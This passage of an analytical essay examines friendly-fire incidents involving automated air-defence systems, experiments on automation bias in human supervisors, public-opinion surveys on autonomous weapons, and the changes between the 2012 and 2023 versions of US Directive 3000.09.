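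Even less is public about the crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. Investigators traced the missile to a Russian Buk launcher in territory held by Russian-backed separatists. The launcher appears to have been operating without the separate radar that normally gives such a unit a wider view of the sky, which would have left its crew with a problem similar to the one in the Tornado case. It has never become public who fired the missile or what they thought they were firing at.

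### Two Phalanx accidents and the USS Gettysburg

In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack on a group of ships off Kuwait, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, strips of metal that interfere with a missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired on the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. This is the clearest case among these accidents of a gun selecting the wrong target by itself.

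In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's reach. The officer chose when the gun could fire, but the gun's checks of course and speed could not distinguish the aircraft from the target behind it.

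The loss of a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024 resembles the Vincennes case more than the Phalanx accidents. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, also equipped with Aegis, was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman during an attack by Houthi drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's crew mistook two returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired a missile at each. The first missile hit its target after the two aircrew had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

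The ship's identification equipment had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also limited its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the jets appeared on their displays as "unknown".

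People made the decision to fire, and investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Washington Examiner, *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*). They also found that people had relied too much on technology in place of their own judgement (The Maritime Executive, *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman's Deployment Citing Human Errors*). The crew could not correct the mistake partly because they lacked practice with the carrier group. The Gettysburg had operated with it on only seven of the 45 days before the accident.

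The people responsible for stopping an engagement were also slow to act. Somebody called over a radio circuit, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second launch, but the delay still left the third jet at risk.

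### Cases from 2026

In February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. In a joint statement quoted in CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas*, the agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace. Fortune (2026) described the incident as a case of mistaken identity and noted that it was the second laser firing in the area in two weeks. The agencies have not explained what part software played in choosing the target.

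A far more serious loss followed in March, when friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. All six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Kuwaiti fighter might have been responsible. Unless an inquiry settles the point, the case is not reliable evidence about automated ground defences. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported a preliminary finding that another American aircraft, not a ground or ship system, brought down the F-16 on 4 December.

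### Human error, bad design or an impossible job

The table compares the better-documented cases.

| Case | Who or what started the engagement | Main source of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The captain | Crew misread a climbing aircraft as descending |
| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | The gun, in automatic mode | Chaff met the firing criteria |
| Yugiri, 1996 | An officer ordered fire | Towing aircraft still within the gun's reach |
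| Tornado, 2003 | The crew, in the British account | Broad criteria and no identification signal |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The launcher, after an order to make it ready | False track and a misunderstood mode |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain | Faulty equipment and a poor picture of the airspace |

Military inquiries can act most quickly on a finding of human error, by disciplining or replacing somebody. Human error does explain part of what happened. The Gettysburg's captain had information that should have prevented the shot, and the Patriot director gave an order without understanding its effect. But it is a poor explanation of the Tornado loss, because the crew that fired followed the rules and their training. Another crew trained the same way would probably have done the same.

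Bad design as an explanation fits more of the cases. Tighter criteria might have saved the Tornado, and a separate command to fire would probably have saved the F/A-18. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode mostly gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. The US military also tends to fix requirements early and do most of its evaluation with users late, when the design is difficult to change. *Machine Failing* similarly traces accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software.

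A more pessimistic explanation is that nobody could do the supervisor's job reliably. Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre, described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Bode and Watts conclude that operators are "unintentionally, set up to fail".

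Bode and Watts list three things an operator needs to exercise meaningful control: an understanding of how the system works, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to question what the machine proposes. The crew that shot down the Tornado did not understand the situation because their battery was cut off. The Patriot director did not understand how the system worked. The ten-second window claimed for flight 752 would have left the operator little chance to question the machine's proposal. Better equipment or training could have provided both kinds of understanding, so the job looks more badly supported than impossible, though it is harder to give operators more time against a fast missile.

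Hawley does not conclude that armed forces should give up automation. An operator who intervened too often during a large ballistic missile attack could be overwhelmed, and would do harm by trusting the machine too little. He asks for crews who accept that the system makes mistakes, training built on difficult cases, and a development process that lets designers change the system after watching people use it.

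Tests after 2003 might have shown whether the mistakes came from bad design or from a job that crews could not do. Hawley reported in 2017 that the same sort of mistakes still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. This supports the view that the job was impossible, but not decisively, because the army had not yet tried the full remedy. It had neither lengthened training much nor kept crews in their posts long enough to become expert.

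### What armed forces changed

After the F/A-18 loss, the US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley judged that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

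This restriction is the clearest reversal of delegation in these cases, and it counts against the view that fatal errors never led armed forces to take authority back. However, it carried little risk at the time because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out whether commanders would have kept it while missiles were landing on their troops. The army also kept the automatic mode in the system, so a later commander could restore the authority without new equipment.

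The army also made smaller changes. It added oversight to the chain of decisions before a shot, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to question the computer's classification. Hawley thought the most important change was that the army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Defense Science Board had asked for more operator control and for repairs to the identification system. Many exercises had already shown that the system performed poorly, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the money and determination to fix it. The RAF recommended that crews test their identification signal with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of failure.

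Identification equipment failed again on the Gettysburg 21 years later. The navy found that the fault affected more than one ship and spent over $55 million correcting problems in Aegis. It started 15 training initiatives and relieved the captain, but withheld the names of the people it disciplined and the penalties they received. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasised training and cohesion within the group. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had not properly assessed the accumulated risk. None of these measures took a decision away from the machine, which is understandable because a person had made the decision to fire.

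The Texas laser remained in use. In April 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Pentagon announced that a safety assessment had found no undue risk to passenger aircraft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn't Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says* (2026). The finding does not explain why the military misidentified a government drone.

### Mistakes that supervisors prevent

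Investigators study accidents, but armed forces rarely publish full counts of correct engagements. One exception is the count of nine missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003. Bode and Watts examined the operators' role in detail for four systems, all of which had been involved in failures, so these cases, like their catalogue, cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

Even a complete count of successful interceptions would omit the most useful figure, which is how often supervisors used their veto to stop a mistaken engagement. A stopped engagement leaves no wreckage and usually leads to no inquiry. Suppose Patriot crews in 2003 had stopped 18 mistaken engagements in addition to the two they failed to stop. The veto would then have worked 90% of the time. If they had stopped none, it would never have worked, but the public would have seen the same two shootdowns.

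A fair test would also include the times a supervisor wrongly stopped a shot at a real threat. Armed forces could collect both figures from system recordings and exercises. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft during the 1991 war, but does not say how many there were or who or what prevented them.

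## Experiments on supervisors and on public opinion

Accident records lack figures for how often supervisors let a machine's mistake through and how often they overrule a machine that was right. Researchers can measure both in experiments, because they know the right answer for every target. They have also used surveys to find out what makes people more willing to accept autonomous weapons, though these were mostly about attack drones or "killer robots", not ship guns.

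### How well people supervise a machine

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the earlier research. Automation bias can lead a person to make errors of omission, by failing to act because the machine gave no alert, or errors of commission, by following a wrong recommendation. The review traced both largely to attention. People monitor an automated task less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, and this is true of experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not fix the problem, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. If that is right, teaching Patriot crews to question the computer could only partly solve the army's problem.

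Few of the early experiments had a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the wings and tail of each aircraft whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most test rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

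Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people who knew almost nothing about AI would avoid it, people with a little knowledge would rely on it too much, and the best informed would fall in between. The table gives their estimates of how often people switched after AI advice.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
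| Familiarity, such as reading about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, such as programming | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall fits the prediction, but a switch is not necessarily a mistake. The advice was right only about half the time, so a person who rarely switched might have been resisting bad advice or ignoring good advice. Participants who had done badly in practice provide better evidence. The share of their switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Experience seems to change how much advice people follow and also help them choose which advice to follow.

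The participants also did barely better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice (53%, against 50% for guessing). Anyone who was guessing had nothing to lose by taking advice. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public was a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would actually identify aircraft, but later results from military cadets cast doubt on this.

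### West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The comparison group was 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. When an AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

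The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between them. Both kinds of adviser were right equally often in this experiment, so the description was no guide to accuracy. On a real ship, a test record should indicate how reliable an adviser is, and the cadets' attention to it would be useful.

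Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. They call this algorithm aversion, or too little trust in a machine. The 45% figure is doubtful. They say they counted only easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. That would give about 260 trials for the cadets (236 cadets, five easier rounds, four AI conditions out of nine, and contradictory advice half the time), but they report 516. If they also counted rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, a cadet who kept a correct first answer would have been recorded as rejecting good advice. The finding on over-trust is more reliable, since cadets who were right more often at the start had more chances to be misled.

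Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training is a likely cause of the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. People were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets were all at an American academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. The cadets also took part three years later, after AI chatbots had become common. The result does not contradict the 2010 review, because even the cadets followed about one in 12 pieces of wrong advice.

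Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. These officers are closer to the people who set policy, but the survey measured their stated trust, not whether they could catch a machine's mistake.

### Why too little trust also causes errors

A supervisor who trusts the machine too much may let it fire on a friendly aircraft, while one who trusts it too little may stop it from firing at a real missile. Kahn and colleagues give the Vincennes as an example of too little trust, writing that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the result. The ship's recordings confirm only that the computer had the right altitude.

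How much each kind of error matters depends on how often the machine is right. Let *q* be the probability that a proposed engagement is correct, *a* the share of correct engagements that the supervisor wrongly stops, and *b* the share of mistaken ones that the supervisor wrongly allows. The share of all decisions that end in error is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

With no supervisor it would be 1 − *q*. A supervisor therefore reduces the number of errors only if

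*a* < (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) / *q*

Suppose the machine is right 99% of the time and the supervisor resists bad advice as well as the cadets did, so *b* is 8.3%. Then the supervisor reduces total errors only if *a* is below about 0.9%. A supervisor who wrongly stopped 2% of correct engagements would cause more errors than the machine would have made alone. If the machine were right only half the time, as the AI was in these experiments, almost any attentive supervisor would improve on it.

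This calculation counts all errors equally, which no navy would do. A wrong shot at an airliner can kill hundreds of people, while a wrong veto may be harmless if the ship has time for a second shot. Still, it shows why results from a machine that is wrong half the time are a poor guide to supervising one that is nearly always right. However, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

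The experiments also differ from automatic mode in the effect of doing nothing. Participants gave their own answer first, so anyone who did nothing more ignored the machine, whereas a Phalanx in automatic mode would fire. People who tend to leave things as they are would seem sceptical of the machine in the experiment and trusting at the ship's panel. The low rate at which cadets followed bad advice is therefore weak evidence of how often they would use a time-restricted veto.

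A 12-minute survey also could not reproduce the hours of boredom that worried Hawley. The design could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

### Protecting one's own forces

The survey experiments on autonomous weapons began with a dispute over public conscience. Campaigners for a ban often cite public opposition, partly because a clause in the law of war refers to the "dictates of public conscience". In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. Most military personnel in the survey opposed them too, as Carpenter recalled in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), an article on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva.

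*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added reasons for having the weapons. Opposition fell when the weapons were more useful than the alternatives, and also when rivals were developing them. People became more willing to see the weapons used if they would protect American forces. Horowitz later told an audience that moral qualms "go away" when rivals are developing the weapons, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* in The Colgate Maroon-News.

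Carpenter fairly objected that these scenarios encouraged people to think about military advantage and left out the moral concerns. The experiment is good evidence that opinions shift when people hear a military argument, but it does not show what they would think after hearing both sides. In a reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz called Carpenter's survey the starting point for the experiment. The two sets of results are compatible, because most people can oppose a weapon in general and still accept it for a particular purpose.

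Protecting one's own forces is also different from defence. A drone that attacks a distant village protects soldiers by keeping them away from the fighting, whether it is autonomous or remotely piloted. In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans to choose between the two types for a hypothetical United Nations strike on a suspected insurgent training camp in a Nigerian village (*Algorithmic Aversion?*). Either drone would keep the troops out of danger, but only 7% of participants chose the autonomous one when they had no information about the risk to civilians.

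Force protection is therefore a weak argument for automatic fire if a remotely controlled weapon protects people just as well. The argument is stronger for a ship facing a fast missile, but the Nigerian scenario had no such time pressure.

Information about mistakes had a much larger effect. When participants learned that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled. When the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to make that mistake, the odds rose by a further factor of ten. These ratios imply that support rose from the 7% baseline to roughly 13% and then to about 60%. A larger advantage in accuracy made no significant further difference.

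Part of the original aversion seems to come from a belief that machines make more mistakes. In a separate survey of 300 Americans for the same article, participants put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remotely piloted one. But people who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer a human pilot. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) similarly found that moral conviction was widespread but that some people's attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. A good safety record for ship guns might persuade these people to accept other weapons, even if those weapons lacked the limits that had kept the guns safe.

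### Being attacked first

Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Opinion shifted once respondents heard that another country was building them. Being threatened by a rival is different from being attacked. The threat is an argument for keeping up in an arms race, and that argument would apply equally to a weapon designed for a surprise attack.

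*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether the enemy's aggression matters. Its survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary by their institute, Peace Research Center Prague, the type of opponent made no significant difference, while information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

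Both opponents in that experiment were threatening, so the comparison cannot show how people would react to an opponent who had done nothing. "Aggressive" also describes a state's general conduct, whereas a crew with an incoming missile a mile away is already under attack. People may judge that case differently.

### Striking objects and not people

No experiment in this group compares automatic fire at an incoming missile with automatic fire at a person. The closest evidence is in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). *Beyond Killer Robots* surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from one to seven. Three uses were non-lethal, including an AI system controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses as more appropriate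 on average than the lethal ones. This suggests that the target matters, though jamming a radio is very different from shooting down a missile.

One of the lethal uses was an AI-controlled "defense system" that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. It received the least support in all nine countries, although its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. People gave higher ratings to AI that identifies potential targets for future air strikes, an offensive use that leaves the decision to attack with a person. Respondents therefore seem to care more about whether a person makes that decision than about whether the system is called defensive, though the two uses differ in other ways.

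The wording also omits most of the features that make a ship's gun easy to accept. "Enemy units" probably include people, a battlefield is not a fixed site, and the question does not require the enemy to have attacked. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled opposition to weigh even more heavily against an offensive version, but they did not ask about one.

They also found that belief in the benefits of AI for society predicted support for the automatic system about four times as strongly as moral opposition to machine killing predicted rejection. This matters for the claim that defensive guns set a precedent, because any growth in public acceptance of autonomous weapons may come from everyday experience of useful software rather than from ship guns, which few people have heard of. A single survey cannot establish that either, because it measures beliefs and support at the same time.

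None of these surveys can show how opinion changed after navies adopted automatic guns. Carpenter's came 33 years after the Phalanx entered service. Public opinion may also have had little influence on the decision to adopt the guns, since navies installed them without much public discussion. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe how governments or armed forces respond to public attitudes.

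### An experiment on the fixed defensive gun

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of a weapon being fixed and defensive. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) varied how much autonomy a system had and measured support, trust and blame, but a test of the claim that fixed defensive weapons set a precedent would also have to vary what the weapon is for. Researchers could describe a weapon to each participant, choosing each detail at random from the options in this table.

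| Detail | Version with the original limit | Version without it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Stays on one ship or base | Searches an area 30 km away |
| Target | Drone with nobody aboard | Aircraft with a crew |
| Duration | On for five minutes | On all night |
| First move | The other side has opened fire | Nobody has fired |
| People protected | The ship's or base's own crew | None; only equipment is at risk |
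| Decision to fire | A person approves each shot | The weapon fires unless a person stops it |

All versions should give the same risk of hitting the wrong target, because in *Algorithmic Aversion?* even a small difference in that risk changed many answers. The experiment would mainly measure how far support drops when the weapon no longer waits for approval, and whether it drops less when the weapon stays in one place or when the other side fired first.

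Such a study would need about 3,100 people to detect a five-point effect of any one detail, assuming support near 50% and the usual standards of statistical power. It would need about 12,500 to detect that a detail changes the drop in support by five points.

A small addition would test whether acceptance spreads from one weapon to another. Half of another group would judge a ship's gun and then a loitering munition, and the other half only the munition. If those who had just approved the gun were more willing to accept the munition, that would be direct evidence that acceptance carries over, at least for the length of a survey. They might also become less willing, if the comparison made it more obvious that the munition lacks the gun's limits. Asking serving officers and defence officials the same questions would be more informative, because they write the rules under which crews switch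 these weapons on.

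## Written rules in the United States and Britain

Signed and dated rules are better evidence of what officials accepted than survey answers are. The most detailed rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), no other country had yet published such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons. The department replaced the text in January 2023. Comparing the two versions shows which weapons it allowed with less scrutiny and from what date, but not how crews used them.

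### Human judgement without a human in the loop

Both versions of the American directive require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A captain can exercise that judgment by deciding to put a Phalanx in automatic mode for ten minutes during an attack, even though nobody then approves the individual shots. Neither version requires a human in the loop, although people often think American policy does.

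The department kept this phrase in the new text. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that changing it would have been very significant, because American diplomats had made it central to their position at the United Nations.

The US directive on autonomous weapons has never clearly defined "appropriate", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations called the wording deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on where a weapon operates. One fixed requirement would be hard to apply both to a gun with four seconds to fire and to a munition that circles for hours. But the vagueness makes it hard for an outsider to prove that any weapon falls short, and the Harvard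 Human Rights Clinic criticised both versions of the directive for being vague.

The directive determines which weapons need an extra review by senior officials, but it does not ban any type of weapon. Many people, including some in the Defense Department, believe that it does, according to the legal website Lawfare.

The directive's lack of an approval requirement mattered in early 2026, when the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic. The company had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Arms Control Association reports. If the directive had required a human in the loop, the term on weapons would have added little.

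### Who has to approve a weapon

Under the 2023 text, an autonomous weapon without an exemption needs two senior reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. For the second review, before troops receive the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined the weapon.

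An exempt weapon skips both reviews, but it still needs a legal review, realistic tests and approval through the ordinary procurement system, and the requirement for human judgement still applies. The exemption is therefore evidence only that officials thought some weapons needed less scrutiny.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The US Department of Defense's 2012 text required three officials to request the waiver together. Since 2023 any one of four can request it, if Scharre is right about a change from "and" to "or". The 2012 text ruled out waiving the legal review, but the 2023 waiver clause has no such exception. This may matter little, because another paragraph of the 2023 text, which the waiver does not cover, requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

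### The defensive exemption, clause by clause

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A person must be able to stop an engagement | Same |
| Targets | Anything except people selected as targets | Materiel |
| Bases with people | Local, static defence | Same, but the weapon may be somewhere else |
| Crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles | Weapon aboard | Weapon aboard or linked by a network |
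| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if deployed on operations |
| Type of attack | Time-critical or saturation | Same for bases and crewed platforms; no such condition for uncrewed ones |

A time-critical attack leaves very little time to respond, and a saturation attack overwhelms the defence by numbers.

Scharre regards the new wording on targets as a simplification that leaves the substance unchanged. Both versions allow weapons to target equipment with people inside it. A designer relying on the exemption cannot make a soldier on foot the target, but piloted aircraft and crewed boats are allowed.

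The change in location is more substantial. Scharre reads the 2012 exemption as requiring people and weapon to be in the same place, so that somebody could shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023, a supervised launcher can be exempt even if it stands on an empty hilltop miles from the base it defends and its supervisor depends on a data link.

Neither version specifies what an exempt weapon must do if that link fails. But both define a supervised weapon as one that an operator can stop even during a failure, and list jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A strict reading would require a remote launcher to cease fire when it lost contact with its supervisor. A programme office under time pressure might read the definition more loosely.

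The 2012 text explicitly covered lost communications only for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which must not start choosing their own targets when the link failed. The department dropped that requirement in 2023, probably with little effect. Under the 2012 text, a drone built to choose its own targets when jammed would have lost its exemption from senior review. Today it would normally need that review because it has an autonomous mode.

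Uncrewed vehicles are the biggest addition. Scharre points out that the department can now put a supervised autonomous weapon, even one like Aegis, on an uncrewed vessel without special approval, and that this permission is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. The omission is probably deliberate, because it recurs in the directive's flow chart for deciding which weapons need review. The chart mentions such attacks in its question about bases and crewed platforms but not in its question about uncrewed vehicles.

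This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for automatic fire, which is that a crew could die waiting for somebody to decide. An uncrewed vessel has no crew to save, yet the condition on its weapon is looser. The drafters may have reasoned that nobody is aboard to fire in its defence, but a remote operator can approve the shot when there is time.

### One interceptor under both texts

Suppose the department wants a supervised interceptor that launches at any incoming drone unless an operator stops it. Whether the interceptor needs senior review depends on its location and purpose.

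| Intended use | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| On a crewed ship, to defend it against a drone swarm | Exempt | Exempt |
| At a remote site, to defend a staffed base against the swarm | Senior review | Exempt |
| On an uncrewed vessel, to defend it against the swarm | Senior review | Exempt |
| On an uncrewed vessel, against one slow drone tracked for half an hour | Senior review | Exempt |
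| On a crewed ship, against the same slow drone | Senior review | Senior review |

The 2012 answer for the remote site relies on Scharre's reading of the text. The text required the weapon to be "onboard" only when it defended a platform such as a ship. For bases, it required "local defense", and an official might have argued that a launcher just outside the base's fence was local.

The strangest result is that a programme to protect an empty boat from a slow drone can avoid senior review, even though a programme to protect a destroyer with 300 people aboard from the same drone would need it. The drafters also treated unoccupied equipment inconsistently. An automatic gun guarding an unstaffed radar station would still need review, because the station is neither a vehicle nor a vessel.

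The exemption from senior review applies only when the weapon defends the uncrewed vessel. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an American effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. A supervised weapon that only defended such a craft could skip the review, but one that picked out ships to attack could not. Defence could include more than shooting down drones. A small boat that came alongside an uncrewed vessel to seize it would be materiel, even with people aboard. Since 2023 the department has been able to develop, without senior review, a supervised weapon that would sink such a boat automatically. Lawyers would still have to examine the weapon, and rules of engagement might forbid firing on the boat.

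The interceptor works the same way in all five cases, and the operator has the same veto. Exempting a weapon from senior review changes which officials examine it before a unit receives it, but does not expand what the weapon is permitted to do in combat. The exemption does affect use indirectly, because commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon for purposes the exemption doesn't cover. Each addition to the exemption therefore gives them more ways to use a weapon that senior officials have never reviewed.

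### What the 2023 revision tightened

The revision also added restrictions. The 2012 text required each engagement to stay within a timeframe that matched the commander's intentions, and the 2023 text adds the same requirement for geographic area. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on time and place. But the commander's intentions set those limits and the text sets no maximum, so a commander who intends to search 2,000 square kilometres for nine hours can comply.

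A weapon that has passed senior review now needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Scharre calls this addition "particularly consequential", but it has less effect on weapons covered by the defensive exemption. An upgrade like the Phalanx's small-boat mode would need no senior review today, as long as sailors supervised the gun and it still defended a crewed ship against urgent attack.

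The 2023 text also specifies that a weapon with an autonomous mode counts as autonomous even if it has a semi-autonomous mode. The US Army would therefore need senior review to acquire South Korea's Super aEgis II sentry gun, because one of the gun's three settings lets it fire on people without a supervisor. A promise to use only the password setting should not be enough to avoid review. The directive's flow chart creates some ambiguity, because it exempts a weapon "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system", and a programme manager might claim that this describes the Super aEgis II. The body of the directive is stricter and presumably prevails.

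The most important change for attack weapons is the 2023 definition of "specific target group", a phrase the 2012 text left undefined. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review if it engages only targets, or a specific target group, that an operator has selected. The 2023 text limits the phrase to a particular group and excludes a whole type of target, so an American equivalent of Harpy would need senior review.

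The definition still leaves doubtful cases. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the operator's original choice allows the drones to find and attack the tanks one by one, or who would be responsible if they hit something else.

These rules are relevant to whether permission for automatic engagement spread from defence to attack. An attack drone avoids senior review by qualifying as semi-autonomous, so it does not need the defensive exemption. The 2023 US directive widened that exemption and made the semi-autonomous category clearer and probably narrower.

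Some of the general wording became softer. Tests must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, whereas the 2012 text used "ensure". The department also explained that minimising failures means reducing them to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. But officials must now document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box to the procurement paperwork, which makes it less likely that a weapon avoids review because nobody asked whether it needed one.

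Human Rights Watch welcomed the extra design constraints and reviews but objected to some changes in definitions. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", since they would now know which criteria they had to meet. This is plausible for weapons that need review, but managers of exempt weapons already had an easier process to follow.

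### Whether the exemption changed anything

The 2012 exemption probably did not loosen any existing rules. By then the Phalanx had been in service for 32 years, and Aegis and Patriot since the 1980s. The directive created the senior review, so these weapons had previously needed only the ordinary approvals. Under the exemption that remained true, while other autonomous weapons now had to pass the senior review as well. The exemption's conditions seem to describe weapons the department already owned, which were supervised and protected people against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one.

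The exemption is still evidence of acceptance, because officials could have put automatic ship guns under the new review but chose not to. However, they wrote the limits into the exemption, which suggests that they approved of a particular kind of weapon and remained wary of automatic fire in general.

The new review may have gone unused for years. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the deputy secretary had granted waivers. Asked again in 2023, the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The public therefore cannot tell whether senior review has ever stopped or changed a weapon, or how many weapons have avoided it because of the clauses added in 2023.

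Those clauses are the best evidence in either text that permission for automatic engagement spread. They extended it from bases and crewed platforms to uncrewed platforms, and from weapons on site to weapons elsewhere. In both cases, the weapons are still used for defence and still target equipment.

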